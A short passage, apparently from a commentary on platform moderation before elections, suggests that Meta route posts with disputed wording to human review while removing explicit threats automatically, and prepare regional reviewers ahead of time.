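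The two arguments conflict less if a platform can act early without removing posts early. Meta has told the Board that its software can either remove a detected post or place it in a queue for human review. Before an election, a platform could use the queue for posts containing words with a disputed meaning and keep automatic removal for explicit threats. It could also recruit reviewers from the regions most at risk and collect the official dates, places and contacts they will need. These preparations cost money, but they don't silence anyone if no violence occurs.
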